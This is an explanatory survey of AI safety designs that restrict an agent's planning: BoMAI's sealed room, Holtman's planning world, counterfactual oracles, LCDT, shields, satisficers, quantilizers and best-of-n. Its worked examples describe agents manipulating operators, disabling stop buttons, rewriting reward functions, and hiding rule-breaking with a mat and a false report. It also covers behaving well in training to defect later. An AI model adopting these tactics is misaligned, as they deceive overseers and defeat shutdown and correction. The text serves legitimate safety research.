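An episode has a set number of steps, *m*. At each step BoMAI prints some text, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to leave, the computer fills the remaining steps with blank replies and rewards of 0 before the door opens, so the episode still ends after *m* steps. BoMAI keeps what it has learned from one episode to the next, but it has no money or machines to carry over.

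Before each episode, the algorithm does three things:

1. It updates its beliefs. It starts with a huge set of possible world models, each with a **prior weight**, which is the probability the agent gives that model before seeing any evidence. Models that predicted past replies and rewards well gain weight, and the others lose it.
2. It decides at random whether to explore. In an exploratory episode, a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses all the actions.
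3. If it doesn't explore, it takes the single most probable world model and finds the policy with the highest expected value of r(1) + r(2) + … + r(m). It adds no leaf value for anything after step *m*.

The probability of exploring is

p = min(1, η × expected information gain),

where η is a constant and the information gain measures how much an episode run by the mentor would change the agent's beliefs about the world and the mentor. In the discussion under Cohen's forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Cohen explains why a human does the exploring. An agent curious enough to learn everything for itself would try killing everyone, just to check whether that raised its reward.

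### How well the agent learns

The theorems about ability assume that the true world is among the agent's world models and that the mentor's way of acting is among the policies it considers. They also require the agent's initial uncertainty to be finite in total, as measured by the entropy of its prior weights. Cohen and colleagues then prove that:

- The squares of the exploration probabilities have a finite expected sum, so the agent asks for the mentor less and less often. The reason is that it starts with only a finite amount to learn.
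- The agent's predictions become accurate, both for what happens when the mentor acts and for what happens when it acts itself.
- The agent eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, apart from a shortfall that shrinks to nothing.

The agent may never completely stop needing the mentor. An exploration probability of 1/*i* in episode *i* would satisfy the theorem, and the agent would then call the mentor about 7 times in the first thousand episodes and 14 times in the first million. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to far surpass its mentor, because it would learn everything it can from its observations, but they don't prove this.

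### How the agent could learn the wrong model

An agent can predict its rewards accurately and still be wrong about where they come from. The operator types the reward as a number, and the computer stores it in memory. One world model might treat the reward as the number the operator types, while another treats it as whatever the memory cell ends up containing. Both models fit the agent's experience equally well as long as nobody has tampered with the memory.

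An agent that plans with the memory-cell model expects events after the episode to affect its reward for the episode, so it has a reason to influence the outside world, and the door no longer protects anyone. The agent might trick the operator into starting something that later changes the stored number. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram doesn't by itself show that an agent will behave well. The same warning applies to MONA, whose theorem also rests on a causal diagram.

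Their remedy is to penalise world models for using memory. Each model is a program that can use unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ cells during one, and its prior weight includes the factor β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. During an episode, a correct model needs to track only the room, because it can compute what happened outside afterwards. The memory-cell model has to predict the reward during the episode, but that reward depends on what the operator does later, so the model must also simulate part of the outside world in its limited memory. If this takes 20 extra cells and β is 0.5, the penalty makes its prior weight about a million times smaller.

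Cohen and colleagues call a world model **benign** if the reward it predicts doesn't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode cause. Their safety theorem assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that every sufficiently accurate non-benign model needs more memory during an episode than the true model does. Under these assumptions, the probability that the agent uses only benign models from some episode onwards approaches 1 as β approaches 0. An agent that plans with a benign model has no reason to seek power outside the room.

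To keep the chance of failure below 1%, the proof requires a penalty severe enough that the true model starts with more than 100 times the combined weight of all models that use more memory. Nobody can calculate the right β, because nobody knows how much memory a true model of a room with a person in it needs. A very small β would be safer, but the penalty would also favour crude models of the room over accurate ones, so the agent would need more experience to learn.

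The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues found that, across ten simulated control tasks, successful agents tended to use wider neural networks for tasks with more variables. The networks were 8 to 24 units wide for the smallest tasks and 400 and 1,600 units wide for the largest. But the assumption is about extending a model of one room to include the outside world, and the study compared different tasks. Several of the agents also learned to act without a world model. Cohen and colleagues offer the comparison only to show that the assumption is testable.

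David Krueger raised a more specific doubt in the forum discussion. To predict what an operator will type, a model may have to simulate the operator's thoughts, including thoughts about what will happen after the episode. A model that isn't benign could reuse that simulation with little extra computation. Cohen answered that operators don't imagine everything in the outside world that such a model would have to track. He is probably right about the outside world as a whole, but a plan to change one memory cell might involve only a few events, all of which the operator has already thought about.

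### One episode, step by step

Suppose a cancer researcher enters the room for a ten-step episode to ask for a research proposal, and the agent has a benign world model.

| Point in the episode | What the agent could gain by influencing the operator |
|---|---|
| The door locks and the researcher describes the problem | A question whose answer will be easy to make impressive |
| The agent prints a proposal | A higher reward if the proposal looks good, whether or not it would work |
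| The researcher asks questions and enters rewards | A higher reward from flattery, pressure or threats, if they work |
| The researcher thinks about leaving | The rewards for all remaining steps, if the researcher stays |
| The door opens | Nothing, since all ten rewards are final |
| The researcher tests the proposal outside | Nothing, whether the test succeeds or does harm |

The agent still has an incentive to influence the operator while the door is shut. Wei Dai, one of the critics in the forum discussion, gives the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes and the agent gives it at step 3, the operator leaves and the last seven steps earn nothing. If the agent says no and then earns 0.5 per step, it gains 3.5, so the same setup that removes its interest in the outside world also gives it a reason to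 keep a sick person in the room.

A single reward that ends the episode would remove most of the benefit of delay, as Dai suggested, but the agent would still have an incentive to give a pleasing answer. Cohen accepted that the design suits only tasks that an operator can judge without leaving.

### Safety before the limit

The theorem doesn't specify the episode after which the agent is safe. Because it is a result about the limit, it allows any finite number of bad episodes first, and one could be enough for a catastrophe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent will learn very early that an open door means no more reward, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible for an agent that starts with no knowledge, but the argument doesn't apply to a language model, which has read a great deal about the outside world before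 its first episode.

Having the mentor run all the early episodes would not close the gap either. Cohen points out in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that the agent's predictions about its own behaviour may still be wrong when it takes over from the mentor, because nobody has tested them.

Dai and Paul Christiano worried that the shortest program that predicts the operator well might be a simulated world whose intelligent inhabitants have worked out that someone is using their predictions. The inhabitants could predict accurately until the agent relied on them, then change their predictions to make it act in their interest. Christiano added that they could invent fast shortcuts for simulating people, which would give their world an advantage under a prior that favours fast programs, as the design's prior did at the time. Cohen estimated a chance of about one in five that such a model would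 dominate at some point, and conceded that this was very high.

The published design penalises memory during the episode instead, which doesn't clearly solve the problem. Such a civilisation could do its thinking between episodes, when memory is unlimited, and leave only a short list of instructions for the episode.

Nobody can run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world many times over and compare every possible sequence of actions. Cohen would replace the exhaustive search with something like Monte Carlo tree search, but says researchers would have to check whether each approximation breaks the guarantee. Replacing the world models with a trained neural network would be a bigger change, because training applies no known penalty to the memory a network uses to simulate the outside world.

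### Whether the room can hold

Cohen and colleagues describe a room that they think a nation or a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded, in turn, by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum and another concrete box with a metal cage that blocks radio waves. The computer is in the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but can't reach the hardware. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If air leaks into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the room. The researchers consider the risk to the operator much smaller than the risk a coal miner faces.

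One commenter would not trust any such room to hold a superintelligent agent, which may understand physics better than its builders do, and asked why the room has to be perfect if the agent doesn't want to leave. Cohen replied that the agent lacks outside goals only if the room is secure. A leak therefore gives the agent both a way out and a reason to use it, because events outside can then affect its reward before the episode ends. By the same logic, resetting an agent every hour while leaving it connected to the internet gives it a short horizon without the isolation that makes a short horizon safe.

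The room also rules out most of the work people want agents to do. An agent in it can't book a table, run a company or test software on a live server. It can propose research, criticise an argument or write a proof for a program in the room to check. If a task needs feedback from the world, the operator has to leave, try the answer and come back for another episode. Another commenter expects owners to be strongly tempted to remove the restrictions for this reason.

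### What the operator takes outside

A commenter argued that once the agent is capable enough, it will manipulate the operator whenever that is easier than solving the problem. Cohen expects manipulation to be harder than most tasks. He would improve the set-up by trial and error, for instance by adding a second person who watches the operator and can cancel the rewards. He considers trial and error acceptable because an agent without outside goals isn't trying to cause a catastrophe.

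Dai replied that trial and error makes people more likely to eventually come across a catastrophic form of manipulation. The ideas that earn the highest reward in the room might also be the ones the operator feels compelled to spread. Cohen thinks extreme harm is unlikely when nothing selects for it. That is a good answer for harms unrelated to persuasion, but the agent does select for persuasive ideas, which are the most likely to spread. The operator could also cause harm simply by building a new pathogen or AI system that the agent proposed.

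Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously than ordinary deception. The agent might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. They answer that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This works if the operator recognises the threat and still does nothing, and it means discarding the episode's work.

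### The 2021 version

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, specify the prior in full and prove that its entropy is finite, which the theorems about ability require. They keep the same safety theorem and assumptions, and again acknowledge that no formal result covers the period before the limit. They add two variants meant to produce correct answers instead of merely convincing ones.

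In one variant, two agents debate a yes-or-no question in the sealed room, and the operator picks the winner. Both lose if the door opens early. The hope is that false arguments rarely survive an intelligent opponent. In the forum discussion, Dai had already pointed out that a losing debater can claim the other one is manipulating the judge, who then can't safely listen to the reply. Cohen suggested that the judge could stop reading and give the accuser a 25% chance of winning. But Dai noted that a debater who really does manipulate the judge would then still win 75% of the time when caught.

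The other variant drops the reward. At the end of an episode, the operator reads about a possible event and enters the probability that it will happen. The agent's score is the logarithm of the probability that the operator gave to the actual outcome. An answer of 80% gives the agent −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't, so the agent does best by improving the operator's predictions. The result becomes known only later, outside the room, but the agent predicts the record of results as a sequence that its actions can't change, so it sees no benefit in rigging the events. This variant would still need the room, because otherwise the agent would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with a better forecaster. The agent might also ignore the operator's question. In Cohen's example, an agent asked how to cure cancer decides that the operator has more to learn about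 economics.

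## Limiting what the simulator may imagine

BoMAI's forecasting variant plans as if its answers could not change events, so it has no reason to manipulate them. Engineers could put other deliberate errors into an agent's simulations, such as an off switch that does nothing or people who never react to the agent. These limits restrict what the planner simulates but not how many steps ahead it looks, so they might suit an agent whose job needs a long horizon.

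### A planning world without a working stop button

Holtman's short-time-horizon agent acts in what he calls the **learning world** and plans in a simulation he calls the **planning world**, which ends after N steps. For a deployed agent, the learning world is the real world. Engineers normally want the two worlds to match as closely as possible, but Holtman deliberately makes them differ, in length and in other ways.

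He treats a stop button the same way. In the learning world, pressing the button switches the agent from "go" mode to "stop" mode, and from then on it does nothing. The planning world leaves out these modes, so people there can press the button but the simulated agent keeps working.

Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 per step and adds up its reward over the next 100 steps. Its world model predicts that people will press the button after 10 steps, and disabling the button takes one step.

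| | Leave the button alone | Disable it first |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate planning world | 10 | 99 |
| Planning world where the button does nothing | 100 | 99 |

With an accurate planning world, the agent gains 89 by disabling the button. In Holtman's planning world, disabling it only wastes a step, leaving the agent with 99 instead of 100 however soon people press the button, so the agent leaves it alone. The same is true for any other horizon, so resisting shutdown has no break-even horizon. The real button still works because the mode switch is outside the planner.

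Holtman protects updates to the reward function in a similar way. Suppose an agent can use a step either to make ten paperclips, for a reward of 10, or to type a new reward function into its operators' terminal that gives a reward of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. An agent that simulates the terminal correctly will type in the new function, and would fight people for access even with a 1% chance of winning. In Holtman's version, the planning world uses the current reward function to score every future step. Typing in a new one then earns nothing, so the agent makes paperclips.

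An agent that never expects to stop also does not prepare to stop, and may begin work that is dangerous to abandon halfway. Holtman notes that a designer could have it follow a prepared shutdown procedure instead of doing nothing.

The agent still has some indirect reasons to control the button, because the button is still an object in the planning world and the people there still believe it works. Holtman's paperclip agent could therefore gain by blocking the button before threatening anyone, unless the simulated people always reach the button in time. The agent might also dismantle the terminal for scrap metal. Holtman would put the terminal far from the agent's factory and keep a cheaper supply of metal close by.

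The deliberate error can cause trouble, because a good model of people also predicts what they do when a control fails. Holtman describes simulations in which people in the planning world had no working terminal and physically attacked the agent. A real agent that plans this way could prepare for a fight that nobody intends to start. Holtman considers giving the simulated people extra weapons so that fighting them looks hopeless, but warns that this might make an agent with an updatable reward more dangerous.

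### Oracles that predict as if nobody will read the answer

An **oracle** is an AI system that only answers questions, but its answers can change events. If a trusted oracle predicts that a share price will rise, people buy the shares, which raises the price. An oracle rewarded for accuracy therefore has an incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a **counterfactual oracle**, which predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. After each answer, a random process decides what happens next:

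- Usually the oracle's episode ends at once with a reward of 0, and only then do people read the answer.
- Occasionally the system hides the answer from everyone, which they call an **erasure**. An automatic process waits for the outcome and scores the answer, for example by −(outcome − prediction)².

The oracle can earn a reward for accuracy only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers.

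Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If people saw a prediction, the company made 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would make 6 if the prediction were erased unseen would make 7.8 if a prediction of 6 were published. The network's error fell to zero for erased predictions but stayed above zero for published ones. An oracle rewarded for accuracy on published predictions would have predicted 10.5 for this company, because publishing that prediction would make it true (4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). The counterfactual oracle is designed to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer, so its published answers are wrong about the actual future. This is useful for warnings, because people want to read about a disaster in time to prevent it.

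Erasing answers in the real world is burdensome, because to score an erased answer about whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to try the treatment without having read the answer. Holtman avoids this by moving the erasures into the planning world, where people always see a blank screen, while real people read every answer. The world model then has to predict how people react to a blank screen, but its data contains no such reactions. Holtman suggests learning from occasions when people asked about something else, because the answers they read then told them as little about the present question as a blank screen would.

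The forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* points out another advantage of random erasures. The random choice comes after the answer, so an oracle that can't predict the choice can't limit its good behaviour to the answers that will be scored. But the post also warns that a trained network might aim for a low recorded error rather than for accuracy, and then tamper with the scoring system if it gets the chance.

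Both versions can fail when there is more than one oracle. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes imagine two companies that each ask a counterfactual oracle about the same prices. Each oracle makes its prediction as if nobody will read its own answer, but takes into account that people will read the other's. With the invented company above, each would predict 4.2 plus 60% of the other's prediction. The two answers are consistent only if both are 10.5, so the predictions are self-fulfilling again. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking a second oracle after an erasure, but Rubi and Johannes expect operators who want an answer to ask again in different words.

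### Simulating people who are also planning

An agent that works among people usually has to predict what they will do, and people make plans too. In a **nested simulation**, the planner simulates someone else's planning. At depth 0, the simulated people act the same way whatever the agent does. At depth 1, they respond to what they see. At depth 2, they also try to work out what the agent is trying to do, so the agent is simulating people who simulate it.

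For example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 6 per shift on the permitted route and 10 if it takes a forbidden shortcut, which leaves skid marks. If an inspector stops the robot, it loses 8. The robot can cover the marks with a mat, which reduces its reward by 1, and file a false report that the mat covers a spill, which reduces it by 1 more. At depth 0, the simulated inspector walks past. At depth 1, the inspector stops the robot on seeing skid marks. At depth 2, the inspector also lifts any mat that has no explanation.

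| Plan | Score at depth 0 | Score at depth 1 | Score at depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted route | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Shortcut, marks left visible | **10** | 2 | 2 |
| Shortcut, marks under a mat | 9 | **9** | 1 |
| Shortcut, mat and false report | 8 | 8 | **8** |

Hiding the marks makes sense only at depth 1 or above, because it helps only if the inspector's decision depends on what they see. Inventing a story makes sense only at depth 2, when the inspector might wonder about the mat. At depth 0 the robot breaks the rule in plain sight, and a real inspector stops it. Limiting the nesting depth therefore makes the robot's disobedience easy to notice and correct, though it doesn't make the robot obey.

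A deeper simulation can also deter the robot. If the depth-2 inspector would also check the false report, the last plan scores 0 and the robot chooses the permitted route.

### A decision theory at depth 0

Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger proposed a general rule of this kind in 2021, in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. Under ordinary causal decision theory, an agent chooses the action with the best effects. Under LCDT (lonely causal decision theory), the agent first cuts the last link in every causal chain from its choice to another agent's decision or to its own future decisions. It replaces each link with a fixed expectation of that decision. It makes these cuts only while choosing, so its world model can still learn how people respond.

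LCDT is meant to stop an agent from behaving well in training just to misbehave later. In one of Shimi and Hubinger's test problems, an agent can't tell whether it is in training or in use. Breaking the rules earns a reward of 1 in training, where an overseer is watching, and 4 in use. An ordinary planner may follow the rules in the hope of reaching the larger reward. The LCDT agent assumes that its behaviour can't affect the overseer, so its choice depends only on the case where it is already in use. It therefore always breaks the rules, which lets developers see the problem during training and correct it. Shimi and Hubinger also considered a weaker version that keeps the causal links through the first N decisions. Even at N = 1, the agent acts deceptively in another of their problems.

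LCDT has serious drawbacks. An LCDT agent sees no reason to ask someone to open a door, because it expects the request to change nothing. It also can't aim for a human overseer's approval, because it expects every action to earn the same amount of approval. It can still make long-term plans that don't depend on influencing anyone, such as starting a paperclip factory that it expects its future self to keep running.

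The discussion under the LCDT post raises further problems. An agent that considers burning a kite someone is flying has to predict both that the kite will be gone and that the person is still as likely as before to steer it left. Hubinger accepts this contradiction because it arises only at the moment of choice. But the contradiction could lead to strange decisions, such as the agent deleting itself to free disk space because it expects its future self to produce the same output anyway. Hubinger answers that developers would see this in training, but that doesn't help with mistakes that depend on a situation the agent first meets in use.

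An LCDT agent can also change the result of a person's decision without changing the decision. If it expects someone to press button B, it can rewire the buttons so that B does what A used to do. It has no reason to hide the rewiring or to mention it. If developers train away every case they notice, the agent will still do this in the cases they miss.

The most serious problem for real systems is that someone or something has to label the agents in the world model. If the model represents a person as a collection of cells, that person has no label, and the planning agent is free to deceive them. A hand-written model of a game can include these labels, but a trained neural network has none unless researchers find a way to add them.

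### Far-sighted agents inside short-sighted predictors

Shimi and Hubinger think LCDT is mainly useful for imitation. An imitator tries to match what a particular person would do next, and can succeed without influencing anyone. *How complex are myopic imitators* uses the term **myopic imitator** for a system that copies a far-sighted process, such as a human, without considering the consequences itself.

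But the person may be planning years ahead. To predict their next step, the imitator has to work out their plan, and when it takes that step, it begins to carry out the plan. If the person would rent extra servers now to gain power next year, a perfect imitator will too, even though it counts no reward after the present step. Shimi replies that the imitator at least adds no deception of its own and has no reason to hide how its simulation works. This is an advantage, but the imitator's safety depends on whom it imitates, much as MONA's safety depends on whose plans the approval reflects.

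LCDT may also make imitation difficult. As one commenter pointed out, an accurate simulation of a person is arguably an agent too, so the LCDT agent would believe it couldn't influence its own simulation and would struggle to improve it. Hubinger called this a real concern.

Language models are first trained to predict human text. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that this training gives a model no reason to consider the effects of its predictions, because people have already written the text. Training rewards earlier computations that help predict later words, so the model isn't short-sighted within a passage. A model without goals of its own can still write down a power-seeking person's next move, and software that executes the text as a command would carry out that move. Later reinforcement learning makes the model's rewards depend on what it writes, so the argument about fixed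 text no longer applies.

A short-sighted agent can act like a far-sighted one even without predicting anybody else. In an example from *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing a button adds 1 to an agent's reward now and subtracts 10 in the next episode. An agent that cares only about the present episode should press it, but it might reason that its predecessor thinks exactly as it does. If both press, it gets 1 − 10 = −9, and if neither does, it gets 0, so it doesn't press the button.

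Uncertainty about the time can have the same effect. Suppose pressing carries a penalty of 10 in every episode after the thousandth. An agent will refrain if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is already past that point. An agent could use the same reasoning to behave well in training for the sake of its later copies, even though the restraint looks harmless here. The post suggests looking for a "dumb decision theory" that ignores such arguments, and LCDT is one attempt at this.

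### Looking ahead only to veto

An agent that simulates less also misses more hazards. A **shield** is a separate component that looks ahead and blocks unsafe actions but doesn't choose among the safe ones. In the classical form described in *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), engineers use a full model of the environment to work out in advance which actions to allow in each state. No such model exists for most environments.

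In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2021) built a shield that needs only a simulator. They wrote 43 safety rules for about 30 Atari games, such as "don't lose a life" or "don't let the gun overheat", and tested seven trained agents from 30 slightly different starting points. Every agent broke 24 of the rules at least once, and only 4 rules held for all agents. In *Assault*, all of them overheated the gun, which they could have prevented by not firing.

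Before each move, the shield simulates the next few steps. It lets the agent take the action it ranks highest if some safe continuation exists, and otherwise tries the next one down. Looking three steps ahead was enough to stop the agent breaking any of the rules the team considered simple, without retraining. With 18 possible actions there are 5,832 sequences of three steps and about 1.9 million of five, so the shield saves time by first checking what the agent would do anyway.

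At five steps, however, one of the two agents tested still broke 26 of the rules in every run, and the other broke 21. In *Bowling*, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the throw. By the time the shield can predict the miss, no action can prevent it, and the shield lets the agent take whichever action it prefers.

*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) describes a way to look further ahead, using "safety critics" to estimate harm beyond the simulated steps, just as a leaf value estimates reward beyond them. If the shield predicts a violation, a backup policy trained to keep harm low takes over. The agent in this version also learns its world model, so the shield's predictions can be wrong.

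A shield can look further ahead than the planner it supervises, and this can prevent two problems that no single cutoff could prevent together. Suppose the planner counts 9 steps and the shield checks 25. The planner then has no reason to take a resource-gathering detour that breaks even at ten steps, and the shield can block a shortcut that does damage twenty steps later.

| Plan | Planner's score over 9 steps | Shield's check over 25 steps |
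|---|---|---|
| Work | 9 | Allowed |
| Take the shortcut, then work | 12 | Vetoed because of the damage |
| Gather resources for five steps | 8 | Allowed |

The planner would choose the shortcut, but the shield blocks it, so the agent works. Although the shield looks far ahead, it doesn't make gathering resources more attractive, because it only removes options. If it instead ranked plans by their reward over 25 steps, gathering would win by 40 to 25.

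The choice of rules matters as much as the lookahead distance. "Don't lose a life" is a sensible rule in a video game, but the equivalent for a deployed agent would be "don't get switched off", and a shield enforcing that rule would block any action that let people shut the agent down.

The shield also has to simulate the planner making a new plan at every step. The investing agent with a four-step rolling window always planned to harvest soon, so a shield that checked only its current plan would find one or two investments followed by a harvest. It would miss the 3,300-fold growth in capacity that replanning produces over 20 steps.

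## Limiting how hard the planner searches

A shield removes only plans that break its rules. The planner still picks the highest-scoring plan that remains, and the more plans it compares, the more that score tends to overstate what the plan will achieve. Engineers can reduce this effect by making the planner compare fewer plans or choose less strictly by score.

### Why the winning plan disappoints

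A plan can come first because it is good or because the planner overestimates it. Suppose that the true values of the possible plans follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner's error for each plan is independent of the true value and just as large on average. Half of the winner's score is then error, however many plans the planner compares:

| Plans compared | Winner's average score | True value | Error |
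|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

If the errors are typically twice as large as the differences between plans, four-fifths of the winning plan's score is error. The errors can come from a wrong world model, as in planner overfitting, or from a reward that leaves out something the designer cares about.

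A depth limit also limits search strength, because the number of plans grows quickly with depth. With ten actions per step, there are 1,000 plans of three steps and a million of six. (Plans that share their first steps also share some of their errors, so the effective number of independent plans is somewhat smaller.) But if each action is a paragraph of text, a planner has more options than it could compare even at depth one. Its search strength then depends on how many candidates it samples.

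### When more search makes the result worse

In the table, more search always improves the true value, although it takes more and more computation. The true value keeps improving because very large errors are so rare in a normal distribution that a high score remains good evidence of a good plan.

Suppose instead that one plan in 1,000 also exploits a bug that adds 10 to its score. With 10 plans, the winning plan's average true value is still about 1.1. It rises to 1.6 with 100 plans but falls to about 1.0 with 1,000, because 63% of the time at least one plan exploits the bug and outscores every plan that doesn't. Someone who tested the planner with 10 plans would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

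An error distribution has **heavy tails** if extreme errors are far more common than under a normal distribution. With such errors, a plan with an enormous score is most likely an ordinary plan with one enormous error in its score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors have sufficiently heavier tails than true values, picking plans with ever higher scores eventually does no better than picking at random. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it.

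In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work out how good the plan with the highest estimated value really is when true values have an upper limit. If estimation errors are normally distributed, the chosen plan's true value approaches that limit as the number of plans grows. If the tails of the error distribution shrink exponentially, improvement levels off. If the tails are heavy, the chosen plan's true value falls back to the average. Even normal errors can make the chosen plan worse than a random one if the errors are largest for bad plans. This could easily happen with a learned world model, which tends to be least accurate in situations it has rarely seen, including disasters.

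### Stopping at good enough

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a **satisficer**, an idea from Herbert Simon, as an agent that takes the first action whose value exceeds a threshold. The engineer sets the threshold, and the planner scores plans one at a time until one passes.

A higher threshold makes the agent search harder. With the normal distributions above, a threshold of 2 stops the search after about 13 plans on average, and the chosen plan has a true value of about 1.3. A threshold of 5 raises the average to about 4,900 plans. An engineer who sets an ambitious target therefore gets a much longer search, even if they didn't intend one.

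Stuart Armstrong raised a well-known objection to satisficing in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). A maximiser always takes the best action, so it achieves at least as much as an agent that settles for less. A satisficer that can modify itself could therefore meet its target by becoming a maximiser, which may be easier than working out a plan itself.

A commenter gave an example of a satisficer making itself a maximiser. Sally, who is satisfied with an expected 9 paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she refuses. She knows that as a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected total is only 8.5. A maximiser would refuse and expect 9, so she rewrites herself as one.

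Other commenters replied that a satisficer that already expects to reach its target has no reason to change. Armstrong's argument shows that a satisficer would find becoming a maximiser acceptable, but not that it would prefer this to other acceptable plans. Which plan it chooses depends on the order in which it considers them. If it considers ordinary plans first and the target is modest, it will probably stop before it reaches anything drastic. Armstrong's objection is much stronger when no ordinary plan can meet the target. The agent could also leave itself unchanged and build a separate maximiser that keeps running after the target is met.

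### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor's **quantilizer** specifies how to choose among acceptable plans. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced her work, describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. The procedure is:

1. Choose a trusted distribution over actions, for example how likely a person would be to take each one.
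2. Rank the actions by their expected score.
3. Keep the top fraction *q* of the distribution, measured by probability.
4. Pick one of these actions at random, in proportion to its trusted probability.

At *q* = 1 the agent imitates the person, and as *q* approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser over the actions the person might take. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, but a strict search for an extreme apple might find the rotten one.

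The safety guarantee has a short proof. Let D(a) be the trusted probability of action *a*, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Actions below the cut have Q(a) = 0. The actions above it have a total trusted probability of *q*, so the quantilizer divides each by *q* to make them add up to 1. An action exactly at the cut may get less. Therefore Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. If the harm c(a) is never negative, then

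expected harm = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ D(a)c(a)/q = (1/q) × expected harm under D.

The score doesn't appear in the proof, so the bound holds however wrong the score is. If a person would do something disastrous once in 10,000 decisions, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 does it at most once in 100 decisions. A maximiser would do it every time if it scored highest. MIRI also reports Taylor's proof that quantilizing is the best strategy that satisfies this kind of bound.

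The same bound also limits the risk that the agent builds a maximiser, which was the objection to satisficers. If people would almost never respond to the task by building one, a quantilizer will rarely do so either. But programmers often start optimisation programs, so a quantilizer that imitates programmers will too.

The bound also depends on the harm never being negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee fails if effects the score leaves out can be hugely good as well as hugely bad. Suppose a company's staff sometimes damage equipment and sometimes repair it, and the two cancel out on average. If the score counts neither, a quantilizer may copy the damage and not the repairs. Carey proves that in this case only plain imitation has a guarantee.

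Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the designer wanted it to hop forward. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate the best-scoring human demonstrations. They did better than a maximiser on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, at *q* = 0.01. On the other two they did somewhat worse than imitation, even in a pinball game where the theory gives a guarantee. Carey points out that such networks only approximate a quantilizer. A writer for Forethought's newsletter considers it an open problem how to train a quantilizer.

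Quantilizing is least useful when people rarely think of good plans. If only one human plan in a million would solve a problem, the engineer needs a *q* of about one in a million to select it reliably, and the bound then allows a million times the usual harm.

### Why the bound weakens over many steps

If the agent quantilizes separately at each of *T* steps, each step can make an action up to 1/q times as likely. A whole sequence can become up to (1/q)ᵀ times as likely, so the bound on expected harm grows by the same factor. With *q* = 0.1 and five steps, that factor is 100,000.

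The bound can be exact. Suppose some harm requires five unusual steps in a row, and a person would take each with probability 1/10, so they would do the harm once in 100,000 runs. If the unusual action scores highest at every step, the quantilizer takes all five and does the harm every time, although no single step is rare for a human.

If an agent quantilizes at every step, its expected total harm stays within 1/q times the trusted total as long as the steps don't affect one another and each does its own separate harm. The factors of 1/q can multiply when harm needs several steps together, as in multi-step reward hacks. The engineer can avoid this by having the agent sample a policy for the whole run once and then follow it, without quantilizing again after each action. That restores the single factor of 1/q, but it requires a trusted distribution over whole policies.

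### Best-of-n with a cap

Language-model developers often use a simpler method, **best-of-n**. The model writes *n* answers, a second model scores them, and the program returns the highest-scoring answer. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes, this needs no extra training, but a larger *n* makes it easier to find answers that exploit mistakes in the scoring.

A cap on *n* gives nearly the same protection as a quantilizer. An answer can be chosen only if the model writes it, and the chance that it does so in *n* attempts is at most *n* times the chance in a single attempt. Expected harm is therefore at most *n* times that of a single answer. In the example with normal errors, best-of-100 picks a plan with a true value of 1.77, while a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 and the same bound on harm gets 1.88.

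Researchers usually measure how far a method departs from the original model by the **KL divergence**, the average of log(new probability/old probability) over the new model's answers. It is 0 if nothing has changed. For best-of-n, many papers had used the formula

log n − (n − 1)/n.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula gives only an upper limit on the divergence. If a model has just two equally likely answers and one scores higher, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The paper also proves that best-of-n scores higher than a single answer at most n/(n + 1) of the time.

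| n | KL divergence, at most | Beats a single answer, at most | Expected harm, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% | 2 times |
| 10 | 1.40 | 91% | 10 times |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99% | 100 times |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 1,000 times |

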